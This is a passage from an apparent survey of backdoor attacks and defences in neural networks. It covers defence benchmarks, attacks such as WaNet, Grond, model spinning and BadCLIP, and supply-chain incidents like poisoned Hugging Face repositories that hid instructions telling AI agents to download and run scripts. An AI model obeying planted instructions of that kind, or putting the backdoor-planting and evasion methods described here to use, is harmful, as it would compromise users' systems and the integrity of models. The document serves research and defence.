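Nguyen and Tran reported that their input-aware attack and WaNet both withstood Neural Cleanse and Fine-Pruning, but in this comparison each defence removed nearly all of the input-aware backdoor and most of WaNet. Blended, a simple data-poisoning attack, resisted almost every repair method.

The results conflict partly because the groups tested different things. Nguyen and Tran measured how the model behaved as they deleted neurons, while BackdoorBench's version of Fine-Pruning also fine-tunes the model afterwards. With Neural Cleanse, chance probably matters too. It repairs only models it has flagged, and it left the Blended model unchanged. Ma and colleagues found that it identified the target of 4 out of 10 input-aware models on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues repeated their tests with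 five random seeds and found the detection step very unstable. A single successful repair therefore doesn't refute Nguyen and Tran's result.

The models may also have been easier to repair than the originals. Fine-tuning raised the input-aware model's clean accuracy from 90.7 to 93.1 percent, while the attack paper reported 94.65 percent. WaNet's accuracy rose by 2 points. These gains suggest that the models hadn't finished training, which fits the shortened runs that Xu, Xu and Zhu found in BackdoorBench.

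Unfinished training could matter because it leaves a model more to learn during fine-tuning. In the 2024 version of the benchmark, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two models that had the same clean-label backdoor. One already classified 99 percent of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, so it had little left to learn and its neurons hardly changed. The other classified only 92 percent correctly, so fine-tuning changed it much more and weakened the backdoor. The second model had been trained on more poisoned data, so more poison can make a backdoor easier to remove.

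Unfinished training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. On Tiny ImageNet, the input-aware attack and WaNet both succeeded about 99 percent of the time, and fine-tuning didn't raise clean accuracy. It still cut their success rates to 1.7 and 0.2 percent respectively, while Blended stayed at 97.7 percent. One possible reason is that the near misses in their training have already trained the model not to respond to things that resemble the trigger, and a little clean training may extend this to the trigger itself. Lin and colleagues didn't test this.

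Evading detectors and surviving repair are evidently different abilities, and the attack papers mostly tested evasion. The comparison by Lin and colleagues doesn't include LIRA or the blind attack, so it doesn't show how well they survive repair. Some evidence suggests that a latent constraint helps an attack survive, since DEFEAT withstood a teacher-based repair like NAD better than other attacks did.

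### Larger images, newer networks and clean models

Wu and colleagues ran 11,492 combinations of attack and defence for the 2024 benchmark. With 5 percent of the data poisoned, most defences weakened most backdoors without much loss of clean accuracy. The defences did worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three easier datasets. Even after a successful repair, the model may give a truck image containing the trigger a wrong label other than the one the attacker chose. This happened more often on datasets with more classes.

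How well a defence works also depends on the type of network. When Wu and colleagues repaired vision transformers in 2022, fine-tuning and Neural Cleanse reduced the attack success rate but also damaged clean accuracy. Anti-Backdoor Learning failed to stop most of the attacks.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, ran more than 3,000 experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and the full ImageNet dataset, using five attacks including WaNet. On ImageNet, only one defence, Meta-Sift, worked against all three attacks they could compare there (BadNets, Blended and WaNet). It kept clean accuracy at about 71 percent and attack success below 1 percent. But Meta-Sift selects clean examples from the training set, so someone who has only the model cannot use it. NAD and i-BAU, which such a person could use, destroyed the model's clean accuracy.

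The researchers ran every defence with its default settings and stopped runs that took too long, so some defences might have done better with tuning. Still, their results suggest that a repair that works on CIFAR-10 may not work on a large model. Conversely, Meta-Sift, the best method on ImageNet, left CIFAR-100 models with clean accuracy of only about 12 percent.

A customer who repairs a model without knowing whether it has a backdoor may do more harm than good, because repairs can make a clean model less accurate. On CIFAR-100 models without a backdoor, average clean accuracy was 68 percent after NAD and 40 percent after i-BAU, compared with 82 percent for BadExpert, which filters inputs.

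### What the review of 183 defences found

For the same work, Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading conferences between 2018 and 2025. Nearly 60 percent of the defences work on a model after training. In the introduction, they write that over 73 percent of defences "are evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10", but in the conclusion they write that 73 percent are evaluated "only" on those datasets. The second claim is hard to believe, because they also report that most defences were tested on three datasets, which must include at least one other than MNIST and CIFAR-10. About 20 percent of the papers used the full ImageNet dataset.

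The review is also inconsistent about adaptive attackers, who know the defence and try to get around it. According to its introduction, defences "almost never" face such attackers, but the researchers found that about 58 percent of papers considered them (55 percent at AI conferences and 67 percent at security conferences). The count is the better guide, though it doesn't measure how good the attacks were. The Beatrix experiment would presumably be included, although it tried only one extra loss.

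Only 9 of the 183 papers measured how well the attacks they used were hidden, and about 5 percent reported how long the defence took to run. They used BadNets and Blended most often, and none of the five most common attacks was newer than 2021. A defence can therefore have many good results that provide little evidence of how well it works against LIRA or the Wasserstein Backdoor.

### Traces in the weights

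Attackers have mostly tried to hide triggers in the image and in the latent representation. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, tested 12 attacks against 17 defences and found that defences which examine or change the weights could often counter attacks that were well hidden elsewhere. Training had concentrated the backdoor in a few prominent neurons, which a defender could find and prune. This agrees with the results for WaNet and the input-aware attack in the repair table, and with the traces that Tajalli and colleagues found in WaNet's parameters.

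Xu, Liu and colleagues then designed an attack called Grond to remove this weakness. While the model learns the backdoor, an added step repeatedly limits changes to the neurons that contribute most to the backdoor, so it can't depend on only a few of them. In their tests, Grond survived defences better than the 12 earlier attacks, and adding the step to other attacks made them harder to remove too. The step requires control over the training loop, which gives a malicious trainer another advantage over someone who only supplies data.

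In their review, Abad and colleagues describe Grond as stealthy in the image, the latent representation and the weights. This isn't an independent judgement, because all four of Grond's designers co-wrote the review.

Arazzi and Nocera use the weights in a different way. They attach a small set of extra parameters, called a low-rank adapter, to the frozen model and train it to recognise one class at a time. If the model already has a shortcut to a class, the adapter should need only a small change in a direction that the existing weights support. Their score for a class c is

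score(c) = alignment with the existing weights − relative size of the change

with both quantities first rescaled to make the classes comparable. They compute it once with real clean images and once with images generated from the model itself. For 89 models with BadNets, Blended or WaNet backdoors, the two versions agreed on a class in 69.7 percent of cases, and that class was almost always the attacker's target (98.4 percent). When they disagreed, the defender had about two candidates to consider, and these included the target 63.0 percent of the time. The attackers had poisoned 20 percent of the training data, which is a lot, so the signal may be weaker in more careful attacks.

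### Other triggers after a repair

The repair results above measure whether the attacker's original trigger still works. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad and colleagues also searched repaired models for alternative triggers. They repaired CIFAR-10 models with either NAD or BAN, a newer method that fine-tunes a model while disturbing its neurons. The table shows the success rates after repair, in percent.

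| Repair | Backdoor | Original trigger | Alternative triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAN | WaNet | 8.6 | 82.0 |
| BAN | Input-aware | 21.1 | 74.2 |
| NAD | WaNet | 10.4 | 68.1 |
| NAD | Input-aware | 10.4 | 85.0 |

By the usual measure, both repairs had worked, since about 10 percent is chance level. But small changes to the image could still produce the attacker's label in most cases. The NAD test also favoured the defender, because the teacher was a clean model trained on the full unpoisoned dataset. A defender with such a teacher could use it instead of the suspect model.

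The researchers also tried retraining models on the alternative triggers with correct labels. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, a new search for triggers then succeeded on 99 percent of images. For the input-aware model, the search succeeded on 10 percent of images when changes were limited to 8 grey levels and on 74 percent when the limit was 32.

It is less certain that the alternative triggers use what is left of the backdoor. The search uses the model's gradients to compute a new change for each image, much like an ordinary adversarial attack, and such attacks easily fool image classifiers that have no backdoor. Abad and colleagues steer the search along the direction in which the original trigger moved the latent representation, but they don't report the same search on models that never had a backdoor. Huynh and colleagues made that kind of comparison for COMBAT and found that, without a special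 penalty, most of the effect was adversarial noise.

Evidence is easier to interpret when it comes from triggers that were not optimised for each image. Wu and colleagues found that a model trained to respond to one hidden text string was also likely to respond to other strings of the same length. It is still unclear how many such triggers work after the model is repaired.

### When detection is impossible in theory

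*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors can't be detected by any efficient method. The paper gives separate results for defenders who can only query a model and those who can read its weights.

The result for defenders who can only send inputs and read the answers applies to any classifier. It relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The malicious trainer adds a part to the model that checks whether certain small details of the input form a valid signature. If they do, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. The attacker can sign any input by changing it slightly. A defender without the key can't find an input on which the altered model differs from the original, because that would require forging a signature.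 The guarantee doesn't cover defenders who have the weights, who might notice the added part.

The result for defenders who have the weights is stronger but covers far fewer models. It applies to random Fourier features, a method in which the trainer draws the inner part of the model at random and trains only the final layer. A malicious trainer draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. If certain lattice problems are as hard as assumed, no efficient test can tell the two distributions apart, even with the complete model and the training data. The paper has a similar result, under a different assumption, for a simple network with one hidden layer of random units.

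The two theorems rule out a general test that could certify any model as free of backdoors, whoever trained it. Neither shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor from someone who has the weights of a deep network trained in the usual way, such as those in the WaNet or LIRA experiments. Those attacks have no proof of undetectability, and several leave traces that defenders have measured. The theorems also concern only detection, so a defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might still be able to remove it, for example by retraining the model or altering its inputs.

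## How could an attacker gain control over training, and what prevents it?

If no general test can certify that a finished model is free of backdoors, its owner has to rely partly on knowing who trained it and what code they used. Researchers disagree about how often an attacker could realistically interfere with the trainer or the code.

### Is control over training a realistic assumption?

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) presented poisoned data as a more realistic threat than attacks that require control of the model. *Mithridates* (2023), a method for auditing training pipelines, covers only poisoned data, which practitioners consider a credible threat, and excludes attacks on the supply chain. *Real is not True* (2024), which attacks deepfake detectors, also limits the attacker to poisoning data. The attacker can't change the loss or the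 training schedule, and the paper argues that these limits reflect plausible real situations.

Dawson, Umer and Polikar (2022) make the fullest case against assuming that an attacker controls training, in *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks*. They argue that if an outsider had that much access, the victim would already have suffered a catastrophic security failure. They add that companies rarely outsource training, and that a provider that planted backdoors would ruin its reputation. They also object to triggers that cover the whole image, because a camera can't add precise noise to everything it records. They make that last point about other attacks, but it also applies to LIRA. It applies less to WaNet, whose warp survived being photographed.

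Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that an attacker who only contributes code needs less access than one who trains the model, and they cite real attacks on software repositories as evidence that compromised code is a realistic threat. *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (2024) links attacks that modify training to models that people download from a third party and use directly. In their 2026 work on alternative triggers, Abad and colleagues still list outsourced training among "realistic deployment scenarios", although their experiments leave the training procedure unchanged.

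The two sides partly have different attackers in mind. The argument from reputation is about a known company with paying customers, and it is weak when the attacker is someone who uploads a model anonymously. The security failures in the other argument would indeed be catastrophic, but several happened in 2026 alone.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry, mostly in Europe and North America.

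| Answer | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Use models from third parties and fine-tune them | 48.1% |
| Use no third-party models | 24.3% |
| Outsiders have no access to the training data | 71.6% |
| Outsiders have access to the training data | 6.6% |
| Outsiders have access to the training data and can also submit inputs | 4.7% |

A backdoor attacker usually needs both kinds of access in the last row, one to plant the backdoor and the other to use it. The low figure is a problem for the sceptics, because it concerns data poisoning, the attack they consider realistic. A supplier can still reach the data indirectly, since at least 42 percent of the participants who kept their training data closed took some of it from public sources. But 20 of the 32 backdoor papers that Grosse and colleagues compared with their survey assumed an attacker who alters 10 to 30 percent of the data, and few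 participants took that much of their data from public sources.

Almost half of the survey participants started from a model that someone else had trained, with full control over the process. The survey doesn't show how many of those publishers were untrustworthy, and presumably most were well-known organisations. Fine-tuning may also weaken a backdoor. Still, based on these figures, downloaded models seem to give an attacker more opportunity than direct access to a company's data does.

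### Published weights

Someone who publishes a model can use any of the training-control attacks, including LIRA, the input-aware attack and those that hide the backdoor in the latent representation or the weights.

Planting a simple backdoor can be cheap. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear fine-tuned a downloadable language model for less than $100 in about an hour. Ten poisoned examples were enough to make it reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. Because ordinary fine-tuning worked, even a publisher with full control over training may not need a special loss function.

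The criminals who have published malicious models so far have used code that runs when the model is loaded, rather than a backdoor learned in training. In February 2025, security researchers found two models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, whose files connected the user's computer to an attacker when loaded. In May 2026, somebody copied the description of a genuine OpenAI model and added a loading script that installed malware on Windows computers (The Hacker News, *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face*, 2026). The malware took screenshots and stole data from browsers and cryptocurrency wallets. The fake reached the top of the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attacker had probably inflated that number.

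In a case from November 2026, a security specialist named Düzgün searched 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, which users had downloaded 2,428 times, according to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026). In the campaign that Düzgün studied most closely, the attackers appended a Windows program to the model file, after the weights. They also edited the chat template, the text that formats questions for the model, so that every answer began with a command for extracting and running the malware. The user still had to run that command. Three other repositories contained hidden instructions for AI agents to download and run a script on their own.

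Such a model appears to the user to have learned something malicious, but its weights are unchanged. Düzgün's free scanning tool looks for hidden programs and suspicious instructions, and can produce a cleaned copy that keeps the original weights, so a WaNet or LIRA backdoor would survive the cleaning. The search doesn't show how many of the 3.27 million repositories have backdoors in their weights.

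### Hired trainers

A hired trainer can use the same attacks as a publisher. The fear of losing its reputation deters a provider most strongly in this case, because the customer knows exactly whom to blame. It deters a dishonest employee or an intruder in the provider's systems less, because neither has the company's reputation to lose.

There seems to be no public record of a training provider planting a backdoor in a customer's model. The argument that one could rests mainly on the threat models in research papers.

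### Compromised packages

Someone who slips code into a package can carry out the blind attack. WaNet would probably work this way too, since its three modes need only the images and labels in a batch. LIRA and the input-aware attack would be harder to carry out this way. The attacker needs the trigger generator afterwards to make new triggers, so they would have to include a ready-made one in the package or retrieve it from the victim's machine. Grond needs control of the training loop as well as the loss.

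Attackers have repeatedly compromised machine-learning packages, many of which come from PyPI, the main public index of Python software. In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a package to PyPI called torchtriton, the same name as a component that the nightly test versions of PyTorch required. Installers fetched the attacker's package instead, and it collected login keys, other files and information about the computer. In December 2024, attackers got malicious versions of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition library, onto PyPI. Those versions used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency.

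In March 2026, attackers obtained a publishing token through the compromised security scanner Trivy and released malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that passes requests to language models. The code stole passwords and access keys. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), these versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times before PyPI blocked them, 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that by August, investigators had linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains.

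The case closest to a blind attack came at the end of April, when malicious code appeared in two releases of PyTorch Lightning, a framework for training models. The maintainers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), describes the code as consistent with credential harvesting. *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security* (Paganini, 2026) explains that the code ran as soon as a developer's program imported the package, and that it downloaded further software in the background. An attacker able to insert code this way could instead have changed the loss used in training.

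In October, attackers compromised LiteLLM again. They put malicious code in Python's startup files, so it ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* that the code stole credentials and could load more code from a remote server. In November, two releases of Microsoft's official toolkit for building AI agents also carried malware in a startup file. They still installed the genuine core software, so the toolkit worked normally while the malware ran, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026).

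Neither LiteLLM nor the Microsoft toolkit trains models, but code that runs whenever Python starts also runs when someone trains a model in the same installation. A package unrelated to training could therefore in principle interfere with it, and a review of only the training framework would miss this.

### Insiders

An employee with the right permissions can change the data, the code and the finished weights, and can see the results. This access allows every attack discussed so far, including those that need repeated testing to tune. The employee may also be able to switch off the checks or delete the records.

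The best-known case involves a former intern at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. *Praktikant plantet ondsinnet kode i KI-modeller* (Samsonsen, 2024) reports that ByteDance dismissed the intern in August 2024 and confirmed that somebody had sabotaged its AI training, but said that its commercial products were unaffected. The company later sued for $1.1 million. A&O Shearman's *Increasing Insider Threats And The Importance Of AI Governance* (2024) lists wasted computing power and a failed training goal among the losses. These losses suggest sabotage rather than a backdoor, since a backdoor attacker wants training to succeed. Neither source explains what the malicious code did.

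NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that, according to former employees, anyone with access to OpenAI's code could also see the technical details of many projects. In October 2026, US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room. The charge concerns spying, and being able to read code is different from being able to change it unnoticed. In August, the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

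### Has anyone planted a backdoor this way?

None of the published accounts of these incidents describes an altered loss or a backdoor in a model's weights, and there appears to be no public record of any other real attack that involved either. Attackers who gained access to machine-learning software stole credentials, mined cryptocurrency or took control of computers. The ByteDance case comes closest to an exception, but the public details don't show what was altered.

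One likely reason is money. An attacker can use stolen passwords within hours, but a backdoor makes money only if the victim finishes the model, deploys it and lets the attacker send it inputs. The sceptics can fairly cite this record.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because an altered loss is harder to notice than data theft. Malware that steals data has to send it somewhere, and users noticed the malicious version of LiteLLM released in March within 79 minutes. An altered loss needs no network connection, and the resulting model passes the usual accuracy test. Investigators who find credential-stealing malware also have little reason to examine every model trained on the affected computers.

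### Comparing the computation with a signed record

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose a safeguard against their own attack. To compute the gradient during training, the framework records every operation that leads from the input to the loss in a computational graph. The blind attack's extra passes through the model show up in this graph.

An expert builds, checks and signs the correct computational graph for the loss, and the developers publish it with the model's code. During training, a verification program compares the graph behind each loss value with the signed one and raises an alarm if they differ. Counting calls to loss functions wouldn't be enough, since malicious code can calculate a loss without calling them.

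The check has to run at every iteration because the attack works even if it affects only some of them. If malicious code alters a random tenth of the batches, a single check misses it 90 percent of the time. About 44 checks at random moments would reduce the chance of missing it to 1 percent. But in the ImageNet run from scratch, the code stayed inactive for the first two thirds of training, so checks during that period would not have exposed it, however many there were. The paper's suggestion to run the comparison as part of ordinary software tests therefore offers much less protection than checking throughout training.

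The defence assumes that the attacker can change only the code that computes the loss and can't tamper with the signed graph. The package compromises of 2026 violate the first assumption. Malware that runs with all the user's permissions could alter the verification program or the weights, and the graph would still match.

Even if the assumptions hold, the comparison is probably weaker against code that alters some of the examples in a batch and leaves the number of passes unchanged, because it works by revealing added operations on the model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say they know of no efficient way around the check that would keep the model accurate. They built a prototype that displays and compares graphs, but they don't report how often it detects attacks or raises false alarms.

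### Testing and reviewing the code

The existing tests of loss code checked only the shape of the result, but a developer can also test its value. If a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, the cross-entropy loss should be 0.693. Code that adds a backdoor loss will usually return a different value. A narrow margin of error in the test can allow for small differences between computers.

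The code in the ImageNet run activated only when the loss was low, so a test on an untrained model would have returned the correct value. Developers would need to test with low losses as well, but an attacker who can read the tests can write code that recognises them.

Human reviewers could spot such a condition in the source code, but only if they read the code that users install. Paganini (2026) noted in *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* that the malicious LiteLLM packages on PyPI in March 2026 contained code that was absent from the project's public repository. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* also draws the lesson that published packages should be compared with their repositories.

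Requiring a second person to approve each release helps until an attacker controls two people's accounts. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker used three engineers' accounts, apparently with stolen tokens. The attacker used one account to change the release process and start the release, another to approve it, and the third to delete the records, as Help Net Security reported.

### Controls on packages

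PyPI recommends lock files, which list the exact version of every package together with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the package's file. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version, so they picked up the malicious one automatically. A lock file protects an installation that is already clean, but if the developer created it after the attack, it keeps the malicious version in place.

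PyPI also suggests waiting before installing new releases, for example by refusing any less than three days old. That would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks, since the malicious releases were on the index for under three hours each time. Waiting only helps if somebody else finds the problem in the meantime. Three days may be enough to catch malware that steals passwords, but changed loss code could sit in a package for months before anyone noticed.

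The main recommendation for package developers is Trusted Publishers, which replaces long-lived publishing tokens with short-lived ones. It also lets a project attach a signed statement, called an attestation, about how it produced a release. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers after the March attack. In October, the attacker took over the release process itself, so expiring tokens were no obstacle. The build records for one version of the software listed a source repository whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen, but such records help only if a person or program checks them against the expected values.

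### Signed models and repeated training

A publisher can sign a model much like a software package, by computing a hash of the files and signing it with a secret key. Anyone can then check who signed the model and whether the files have changed since. This would have exposed the fake OpenAI repository to users who looked for OpenAI's signature. Attackers have used loading scripts and chat templates, so the signature has to cover those as well as the weights. Signing doesn't help if the signer planted the backdoor or unknowingly trained the model with malicious code.

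Reproducible training goes further. The trainer publishes the code, data, settings and random numbers so that somebody else can repeat the run and compare the weights. The two sets of weights may differ slightly even if everyone is honest, because graphics processors can add numbers in varying order, which affects rounding. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Such differences can grow over many steps. Repeating the run also takes as much computation as the original training and requires access to the data, which rules it out for most private models.

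Proofs of training try to let a verifier check a training run without repeating all of it. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which examples were used in between. The verifier repeats only some of the intervals and checks that the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones. Suppose the trainer in the 90-pass ImageNet run had saved the weights after every pass, with the altered loss active in the last 30. A verifier who repeated ten passes chosen at random would include at least one altered pass about 99 percent of the time, using a ninth of the original computation.

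The verifier would notice only if the weights diverge by more than the check tolerates. A generous margin for rounding may also let a small, deliberate change through. A dishonest trainer could also try to forge the saved weights. Cryptographic proofs can in principle confirm every step without revealing the data, but they add a lot of computation.

These methods work best against a hired trainer. The customer already has the data and can insist on an ordinary loss, so if the trainer used LIRA's loss or DEFEAT's penalty instead, the repeated training intervals wouldn't match the original run. The methods are much less effective against code poisoning if both sides install the same malicious package, because the repeated run then plants the same backdoor and the weights match. The verifier would need a separately checked copy of the code.

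Dawson and colleagues propose training a separate classifier on each contributor's labels and combining the classifiers' votes, which raised accuracy on triggered CIFAR-10 images from 12 to 93 percent. This defence has a similar limit, because malicious loss code would plant the same backdoor in every classifier.

### Official guidance

The main official reference is the taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose 2025 edition draws on more than 400 sources. It sorts attacks by the type of AI system and then by the attacker's aim, with supply-chain attacks as a separate class. It has separate entries for backdoor poisoning, clean-label backdoors and model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model itself. It also covers attackers who control source code, including third-party libraries.

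In *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) find this scheme thorough but complicated. Model poisoning, for example, appears under three different numbers. Their guide sorts attacks by technique, and its entry for code injection has no direct counterpart among NIST's attack types. They match it to two entries in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI from the US research organisation MITRE. One covers unsafe model files that a user opens, and the other malicious code that an attacker inserts into a model.

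This kind of guidance helps an organisation list what could go wrong, but it is less useful for checking a particular training run. Kiribuchi and colleagues note that most other guidelines on risk management and secure development don't cover specific methods of attacking AI.

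## Do these attacks work on language and multimodal models?

Researchers designed most training-control attacks for image classifiers, where a generator can change every pixel by a tiny amount, such as from 120 to 121. Text doesn't allow such small changes, because there is nothing between the words "rage" and "anger". A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. A generator that added faint noise to the embedding of "rage" would produce numbers that match no token, so the attacker couldn't type the result into a model.

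Trigger generators for text are hard to train with gradients, because swapping one word for another isn't a slight change. Early attackers inserted triggers they chose by hand, such as the rare token "cf" or a whole sentence. These insertions tend to disrupt the text, so a simple filter can often find them.

### Learning which words to replace

Qi, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Turn the Combination Lock*, replace words with near-synonyms instead. Their attack, learned word substitution, trains a trigger inserter together with the victim's classifier. For each word, it collects up to five candidates from HowNet, a dictionary that breaks meanings down into basic units. The inserter, which is built on the language model BERT, gives each candidate a probability:

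p(s) = exp((s − w) · q) / Σ exp((s′ − w) · q)

Here w is the embedding of the original word, s is the embedding of a candidate, and q is a list of numbers that the inserter learns to produce for that position. The sum runs over the candidates and the original word, whose term is always exp(0) = 1. If there is only one candidate and its exponent is 2, its term is about 7.4, so the inserter picks it with a probability of 7.4 / 8.4, or about 0.88.

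During training, the inserter gives the classifier a weighted average of word embeddings instead of a single word's embedding. It uses Gumbel-softmax, which adds some randomness to the probabilities. The classifier might receive a mixture of 20 percent "rage" and 80 percent "anger", which no real sentence could contain. Because a small change in the weights changes the mixture only slightly, the loss has a gradient that can train the inserter. To produce an actual triggered sentence, the inserter picks real words.

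Both networks minimize the same backdoor loss, as in LIRA. The classifier trains on clean text for 5 passes, then both networks train together for 20 passes with 10 percent of the examples poisoned.

The table gives results for BERT classifiers in percent. The fixed rule uses the same candidates but always picks the rarest one. The ONION filter uses a language model to find and delete words that don't fit their context.

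| Task | Clean accuracy, no backdoor | Clean accuracy, learned substitution | Success, learned substitution | Success, fixed rule | Success after ONION, learned substitution | Success after ONION, rare tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 82.9 | 82.9 | 97.1 | 68.4 | 92.6 | 79.6 |
| Sentiment | 90.3 | 88.6 | 97.2 | 55.2 | 92.9 | 17.8 |
| News topics | 93.1 | 92.0 | 99.6 | 53.9 | 95.3 | 64.2 |

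The rare tokens worked every time before ONION filtered the inputs. They come from RIPPLES, an earlier attack that also changes the loss so that the backdoor survives fine-tuning. That change did not make the tokens harder for ONION to detect.

Learning the substitutions clearly worked better than the fixed rule. Qi, Yao and colleagues don't report using a finished inserter to poison data for a new classifier, so it is less clear that the attacker has to train the inserter and the victim's classifier together. Text is well suited to such poisoning because a dataset stores words exactly, whereas saving an image can round away LIRA's noise. The researchers also don't report how often the rewritten sentences fool a classifier without a backdoor, so some of the success could come from ordinary adversarial examples or from changes in meaning. Some substitutions did change the meaning: "weeks"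 replaced "years", and "load keys" replaced "stock options".

Three people judged 50 triggered and 150 ordinary texts from the offensive-language data by majority vote. They identified 38 percent of the texts with learned substitutions and 92 percent of those with rare tokens. In the learned-substitution test they also flagged 12 percent of the ordinary texts, so they did better than guessing but missed most of the triggers.

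A later defence looks for the words that contribute most to a prediction. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) reports that it lowered the attack's success rate on film reviews by only 2.69 percentage points, from 92.25 percent. The defence probably had little effect because synonyms fit their context, unlike most inserted triggers.

Other text attacks also resemble the image attacks. In *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models*, Xu and Parhi (2025) describe one that uses a language model to write a new trigger sentence for each input, much as the input-aware attack generates a new pattern for each image. Another splits the trigger across several parts of a prompt. Its training data include prompts that contain only some of the parts, paired with normal responses, so the model learns to react only to the complete trigger. WaNet and the input-aware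 attack also train on inputs that resemble triggered ones but should produce normal outputs.

### Model spinning

A backdoor has to make a classifier wrong, because each input usually has only one correct label. With a language model, an attacker can instead make it favour some of the many acceptable summaries of a news article. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) call this model spinning in *Spinning Language Models*. In their main example, a model summarises articles normally unless they mention a chosen name, which makes the summary more positive. The name is a semantic trigger, like the film director's name in their blind attack.

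Poisoned data alone would be hard to prepare, because the attacker would need many articles that mention the name, each with a suitably slanted summary. Writing them by hand takes a lot of work, and writing them automatically requires the very model that the attacker is trying to build. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore use a second model, a ready-made sentiment classifier, to judge the summaries during training. The loss has four parts:

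total = α · task(clean) + (1 − α) · slant(triggered) + (1/c) · [α · task(triggered) + (1 − α) · opposite(clean)]

The "task" parts measure how well the model summarises articles with and without the trigger. The "slant" part measures how far triggered summaries are from the desired sentiment, and the "opposite" part discourages that sentiment in all other summaries. The Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA) sets the weight α, as in the blind attack. The main experiments used c = 4.

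The sentiment classifier takes words as input, but a summariser produces a probability for every word at each position. Model spinning uses these probabilities as weights to average the classifier's word embeddings, so the gradient can pass from the classifier back to the summariser. Learned word substitution uses the same idea to mix words in the input rather than the output.

For BBC articles containing the trigger, the share of summaries that the classifier labeled positive rose from about 41 to 65 percent. These summaries overlapped only slightly less with human-written ones, and summaries of articles without the trigger hardly changed. Spinning had a larger effect on a model that continues a given text, where the positive share rose from about 48 to 94 percent. It also worked for translation, but the quality of triggered translations fell noticeably. Some articles were so negative that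 no coherent summary of them could be positive.

These figures probably overstate how strongly a reader would notice the slant. The same sentiment classifier was used to train the model and to score its output, so the model may have learned to write text that scores well on that classifier. One sample text keeps repeating the word "fantastic". Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov leave tests with human readers to future work.

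The attack could also change the model's output when the trigger was absent. For patents, the share of positive summaries fell from about 84 to 44 percent, presumably because the "opposite" part of the loss pushed these summaries away from positive wording. An owner could notice this by comparing the summaries' sentiment with that of a clean model's summaries, although the usual quality score stayed almost the same.

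The loss weights mattered more than in the earlier test on two-digit numbers. With a fixed α of 0.95, 71 percent of triggered summaries were positive, but with 0.99 only 42 percent were, about the same as without an attack. MGDA reached 65 percent without a search for the right weight. A well-chosen fixed weight can therefore produce a stronger slant than MGDA, with somewhat lower summary quality, but a blind attacker would have no way to find that weight. When the researchers dropped the bracketed parts of the loss, nearly all triggered summaries counted as positive but had almost nothing in common with the reference summaries.

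An attacker can use a spun model to write poisoned training data for other models. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov added about 80,000 generated summaries to a training set of about 204,000 examples. A new model trained on this data gave positive summaries for 54 percent of triggered articles, about half the increase that direct control of training achieved. The rate was 48 percent when a general language model was spun before the victim trained it to summarise, and 45 percent when a spun summariser was fine-tuned on clean articles. Controlling an early stage of training was therefore less effective than poisoning the data at the final stage.

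### Two routes into an image-text model

*BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of poisoned data and training control. It attacks CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into lists of numbers and learns to make the lists for matching pairs similar. In the data-only route, the attacker adds poisoned image-caption pairs to a dataset and the victim trains on it normally. In the training-control route, the attacker also trains the model with extra losses and then publishes it.

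The poisoned data are the same in both. The attacker adds a small pattern resembling a QR code to the image, covering about 0.5 percent of it, and mixes a phrase about the target, in this case a banana, into the original caption. The attacker designs the pattern on a frozen copy of CLIP so that the latent representations of triggered images are close to each other and to those of real bananas. The attacker also selects examples whose altered captions are, on average, close to descriptions of the target. In the main experiments, the attacker poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 pairs, or 0.3 percent.

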